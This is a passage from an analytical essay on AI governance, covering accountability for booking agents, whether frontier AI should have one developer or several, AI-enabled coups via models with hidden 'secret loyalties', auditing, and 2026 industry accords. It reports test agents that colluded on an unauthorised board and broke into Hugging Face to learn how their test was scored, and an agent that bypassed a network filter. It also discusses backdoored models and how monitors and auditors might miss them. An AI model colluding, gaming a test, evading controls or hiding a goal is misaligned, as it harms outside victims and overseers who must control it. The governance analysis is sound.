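Logs help after something has gone wrong. Suppose someone uses Farah's passport details for fraud a week after her trip. If her agent, the travel company's agent and the payment firm all recorded the same task number, an investigator could join their records and find out who had received the details. No single company would need to hold the full record in advance. Each could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its log with an outsider, who could then detect any later changes without reading the contents. But a company that may be at fault won't volunteer its log, so a court or regulator must be able to demand it, and must set a minimum time for keeping it.

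Liability gives companies a reason to be careful even when no one is monitoring them. A workable rule might make users responsible for what they ask for and providers responsible when the agent does something else. If Farah asks for two nights and her agent books twenty, its provider would pay for the other eighteen. The Perplexity ruling makes such a rule more urgent, because developers who have persuaded a court that the customer is the one using the shop's website will be tempted to argue that she also made the purchase, including any mistakes. Liability depends on courts being able to identify the responsible party and make it pay, which is difficult if the agent is free software written by volunteers, or if its operator is anonymous or in another country.

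A reputation system would let agents avoid partners that have cheated others. It sounds like the most decentralised of these ideas, since thousands of users supply the ratings, but it's easy to corrupt when identities are free. Suppose a fraudulent travel agent has 20 honest ratings of one star each. Its owner creates 180 fake customers, who each give it five stars:

(20 × 1 + 180 × 5) ÷ 200 = 4.6

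A booking agent could use fake identities to give itself excellent ratings. It could also start again under a new name whenever its rating fell, or earn a good record on cheap bookings and then cheat on an expensive one. Charging for each identity, or counting only ratings from people who paid for a booking, would make this fraud more expensive. But someone would then have to verify the identities or payments, which would bring back the central authority that the ratings seemed to replace.

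A supervised market would combine several of these measures. Agents would trade with one another only inside a marketplace whose operator checked their identifiers, held payments until both sides were satisfied, and limited new agents to, say, €500 a day. If a thousand agents tried to buy every train seat to Porto at once, the operator could pause their purchases while someone found out why. The operator would also see both sides of every hand-over within the market, and so more of the chain than any party in Farah's booking sees.

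Like Amazon in its own shop, that operator could also admit, monitor and suspend agents, and would be tempted to use these powers against competitors. A regulator or an independent appeals body would have to supervise it. If there were several competing markets, agents could leave a bad one, but a fraudster expelled from one could join another. The markets could prevent this by sharing a list of banned agents. Whoever kept that list could shut an honest agent out of all of them at once, as the editor of a popular blocklist can do to a small Mastodon server.

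## Frontier AI: one developer, a few or many

Only a handful of companies can build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and some people think there should be fewer. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the atomic bomb, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the strongest version of this idea, the government would merge the country's leading developers into one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

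Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), sets out the arguments on both sides.

### Racing, theft and pauses

Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes deceives its testers, and a fix would take four months. If a competitor is two months behind, the company will lose its lead by fixing the problem. If it were the only developer, it could take the four months without losing customers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

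Competition can also improve safety, because developers look for flaws in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Forethought adds that regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them.

A merged American project would still have to compete with China. If China is six months behind and pooling American chips adds three months to the lead, the project could spend up to nine months on safety before China caught up. But if China then merged its own developers and gained four months, the American lead would shrink to five months. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop the project.

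Fewer developers would mean fewer places from which a spy could steal a model's weights, which matters because one theft may be enough to do the damage. A single project could have the government's best security, but it would also attract more determined thieves and, if it grew large enough, give them more employees to bribe. Forethought can't tell whether the extra difficulty of theft would outweigh the extra temptation.

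A pause is easier to arrange among three developers than among thirty, because each has fewer others to watch. The unilateralist's curse is also weaker in a small group.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom makes a more general case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

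An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to make one. Governments could have closed every physics department, but somebody would still have worked out how, and extortionists or the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes and have no dependable way to solve problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the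 world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive few. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose devastation requires between 1 and 10,000 attackers, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the true number. With 8,000 attackers, the chance of devastation is about 98 per cent. Persuading half of them to change their minds would lower it only to 90 per cent.

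He therefore considers how states could intercept every attack. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. If the tags cost about $140 per person per year, the whole system would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Bostrom also describes milder measures against particular dangers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, for example, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine.

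Frontier developers that keep their weights private and serve customers over the internet work much like those DNA companies. But several supervised companies could do this as well as one, so the hypothesis supports limiting access more clearly than it supports a single developer. A national project would also do little to help states cooperate. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, which he thinks are already well known.

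### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Another response is to make the world less vulnerable. In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposes a version he calls defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. Better ventilation and air filters would slow any airborne virus, whoever released it, and more secure software would protect a hospital from human and AI hackers.

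Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they protect against. Buterin is more worried about what the central authority might do. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. If he is right, a government-led project would give the technology to the people safety rules restrain least.

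The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that if AGI is three years away, the world can't rebuild its ventilation and software in time. He would accept stronger measures to gain time, starting with legal liability for harm. He would consider extending liability beyond the users and suppliers of AI to people whose equipment an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give every owner of a laboratory or data centre a reason to improve its security, though it seems harsh on the victims of a break-in.

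### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

If only one developer built frontier AI, its mistakes would be harder to notice, because few outsiders would have the expertise to find them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski argues that safety "is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could question assumptions and find faults. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need the consent of a few companies to study the best models.

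His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed the policy. The reversal shows that outside criticism can work, but only after people find out about the policy.

Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and Perplexity, wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons with frontier-scale computing power. He concedes that its budget couldn't match those of the largest private laboratories. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because almost everyone in the world survives a plane crash and investigators can learn from it, but they might not be able to learn from a pandemic that a model helped somebody start.

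Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, argues on political grounds in *All Watched Over* (2026) that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-behaved AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a possible future economy in which AI systems decide how to share out resources among people. Barak objects to this and compares such a system to a benevolent dictator, much like Pettit's kindly master. He accepts that AI is dangerous, but points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era too, and that Americans later decided the loss of liberty had not been worth it.

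People would also have fewer choices under a single developer. A hospital that disliked how the only advanced model answered questions about dying could not switch to another. Competition gives developers a reason to sell better models to more people at lower prices, while a monopoly could withhold its best models.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's greatest worry about a single project is that somebody could use it to seize power. A dictator can't run a ministry or fire on a crowd alone. Soldiers and officials have to carry out the orders, and they may refuse. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* is that AI could remove this restraint:

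1. AI systems and robots become able to do the work of soldiers and officials.
2. Leaders have these systems trained to obey them personally, so nobody is left to refuse.
3. Where open loyalty would attract attention, an executive at the developer gives the systems a secret loyalty instead. They behave normally until he needs them.
4. A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack, plan or design weapons that nobody else can match.

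The third and fourth steps make the second easier, but each is also dangerous on its own. For example, someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might take over an army's robots without having helped train them.

The argument depends on human refusal restraining leaders now. That restraint is unreliable, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010 with human soldiers. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Those countries would therefore lose the most protection by replacing human soldiers with AI.

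Replacing soldiers is the step furthest from present technology, because it needs both robots that can fight without people and AI that surpasses the best human experts. But the robots would not have to replace every soldier. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the others from intervening.

Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders rather than be personally loyal to a leader, and Forethought expects pressure on them to do so. But a president could insist that the army's systems obey their commander-in-chief, and a war could cut testing short. It may also be unclear at a critical moment which orders are illegal, for instance if the president and the courts disagree about who is breaking the law.

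Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it. At present, an executive would need many skilled employees to put a secret loyalty into a major product, and one of them would probably reveal it. If AI systems did the development work, the executive could order them to add the loyalty, and each generation of systems could pass it on to the next. Detection methods should improve too, so the danger is greatest when the developer has much better AI than its auditors.

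Exclusive access already exists in a limited form, as with Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5. Forethought accepts such limits but recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups. It would give the most powerful hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, but would normally make AI that gives strategic advice available to everybody.

| Danger | Checks inside one developer | Checks that need several developers |
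|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI replaces staff | Train it to follow the law; make several officials approve major orders | Buy military systems from more than one supplier |
| Secret loyalties | Divide development among teams; have several people review all code | Use one developer's AI to examine and monitor another's |
| Exclusive access | Record how executives use the models; give employees and auditors access | Rely on competition to make developers sell their best models |

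The checks in the middle column are worth having however many developers there are. But the head of a single project could abolish an internal rule more easily than they could get rid of a rival company.

The first few rivals provide most of this protection. Suppose each rival has a 60 per cent chance of finding a secret loyalty in another developer's model, and each developer has a 2 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen. Moving from one developer to two raises the chance of detection from zero to 60 per cent and the yearly risk of at least one theft from 2 to 4 per cent. Moving from four to five raises the chance of detection only from 94 to 97 per cent, but still adds nearly 2 percentage points to the risk of theft. These figures are invented and assume that developers succeed or fail independently, but they suggest why a few developers might be safer than either one or many.

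Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western developers would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Its researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the risk was much higher, and that a single project would reduce it, could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one developer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

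Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The research organisation METR investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

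Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In Farah's booking, each firm could see only part of the chain, but here OpenAI had both built the models and set the test. It had the authority to control its agents and still failed to do so. A single national project could fail in the same way, and if the victim were another department of the same project, that department might have less reason than Hugging Face to tell the public.

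The attack is mixed evidence for the coup argument. Agents that ignore their owner's limits would make poor soldiers for a dictator, although he might not realise this until he had used them. But OpenAI took a week to identify its agents, which suggests that a secret loyalty could be even harder to find, because it would leave no obvious victim.

OpenAI's ownership was more useful after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according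 to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI could withhold the model because it had not published the weights.

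Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Competition therefore doesn't prevent every pause, contrary to the simplest version of the racing argument. But a company can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than one of a year, and each of these companies decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

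### Promises to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

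No company can carry out the other two steps alone, and an agreement between competitors to slow down could also protect them from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

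On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. At the event, the vice-president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks that it works, and an independent committee of the company's board makes sure problems get fixed.

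Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force or penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests.

After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, the companies agreed to create the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have settled those standards.

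The government may do more. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Ferguson is one of its vice-chairs. The force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

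### Designs between one and many

Several companies could compete under common rules but need a central body's approval before training any much more capable model. This would preserve competing sources of expertise while giving the body the power to stop a race. The body could use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine.

Alternatively, a central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests. It would have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, for them to adapt and sell. The project would still be a single point of failure, because a secret loyalty in the original model could survive in all the companies' versions.

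Forethought also suggests limiting how far any one developer can get ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with up to a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) used for its best one. However, every buyer would be another company from which a spy could steal weights.

Governments could also develop AGI together. Forethought has drafted a plain-English treaty for such a project in *An international project to develop AGI*, which it describes as work in progress. The member states could watch one another, but they would first have to agree on who would control the resulting AGI.

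If Buterin were convinced that liability was not enough, he would give three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, shared control over whether large-scale AI keeps running. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that needed fresh digital signatures from all three bodies every week. If any one of them refused to sign, all the chips would stop. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. His aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would only be a temporary measure, since he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers within about five years.

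The number of signatures required determines which mistakes are likely. Suppose each body has a 20 per cent chance of signing when it should refuse, and a 5 per cent chance each year of refusing for no good reason. If their mistakes are independent, the outcomes are as follows.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of missing a necessary pause | Chance of a needless pause each year |
|---|---|---|
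| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Requiring all three makes sense if a missed pause could be catastrophic and a needless one would only cost money. But a needless pause might also kill people if hospitals depended on the chips.

In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht doubts that governments will readily accept decentralised designs. They would give up a means of control they might never get back, and would worry that a rival state could gain a military advantage by centralising. He suggests separating civilian uses of AI from military ones, but concedes that the same systems may be best for both.

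The American government's actions in 2026 partly support him. It used export controls to stop Fable 5 within days of its release, yet agreed to an accord that gives no agency the job of supervising the developers. It seems to want the power to intervene without doing routine oversight. This leaves companies free most of the time but unable to predict when the government will step in.

### Who checks the checker

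If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the contract by finding too much. A public body could assign auditors instead and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. It could also test the auditors on models in which researchers had planted secret loyalties. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's model has a secret loyalty. If the auditor finds 60 per cent of planted loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean report reduces that chance only to about 4 per cent. A clean report from an auditor that found 95 per cent would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent.

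Auditors also need some power to act on what they find. An embedded evaluator could be allowed to stop a training run for two weeks. A regulator or court would then have to approve any extension, much as an outside body could review Google's suspensions of rival assistants. OpenAI survived a voluntary pause of about that length in August.

The regulator could then become too powerful or too friendly with the industry. As a check, courts could overrule it and the legislature could replace its leaders. Forethought also recommends giving information about the most advanced models to employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties, and protecting whistleblowers. A president who wanted to hide a secret loyalty in a model would then have to silence people who didn't all work for him.

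But all of these people would need AI tools to examine a model that is better than they are at finding and hiding flaws. If there is only one frontier developer, the best tools will come from the company under investigation, and those tools may share the secret loyalty of the model being examined. An auditor needs at least one other developer whose models are nearly as good.
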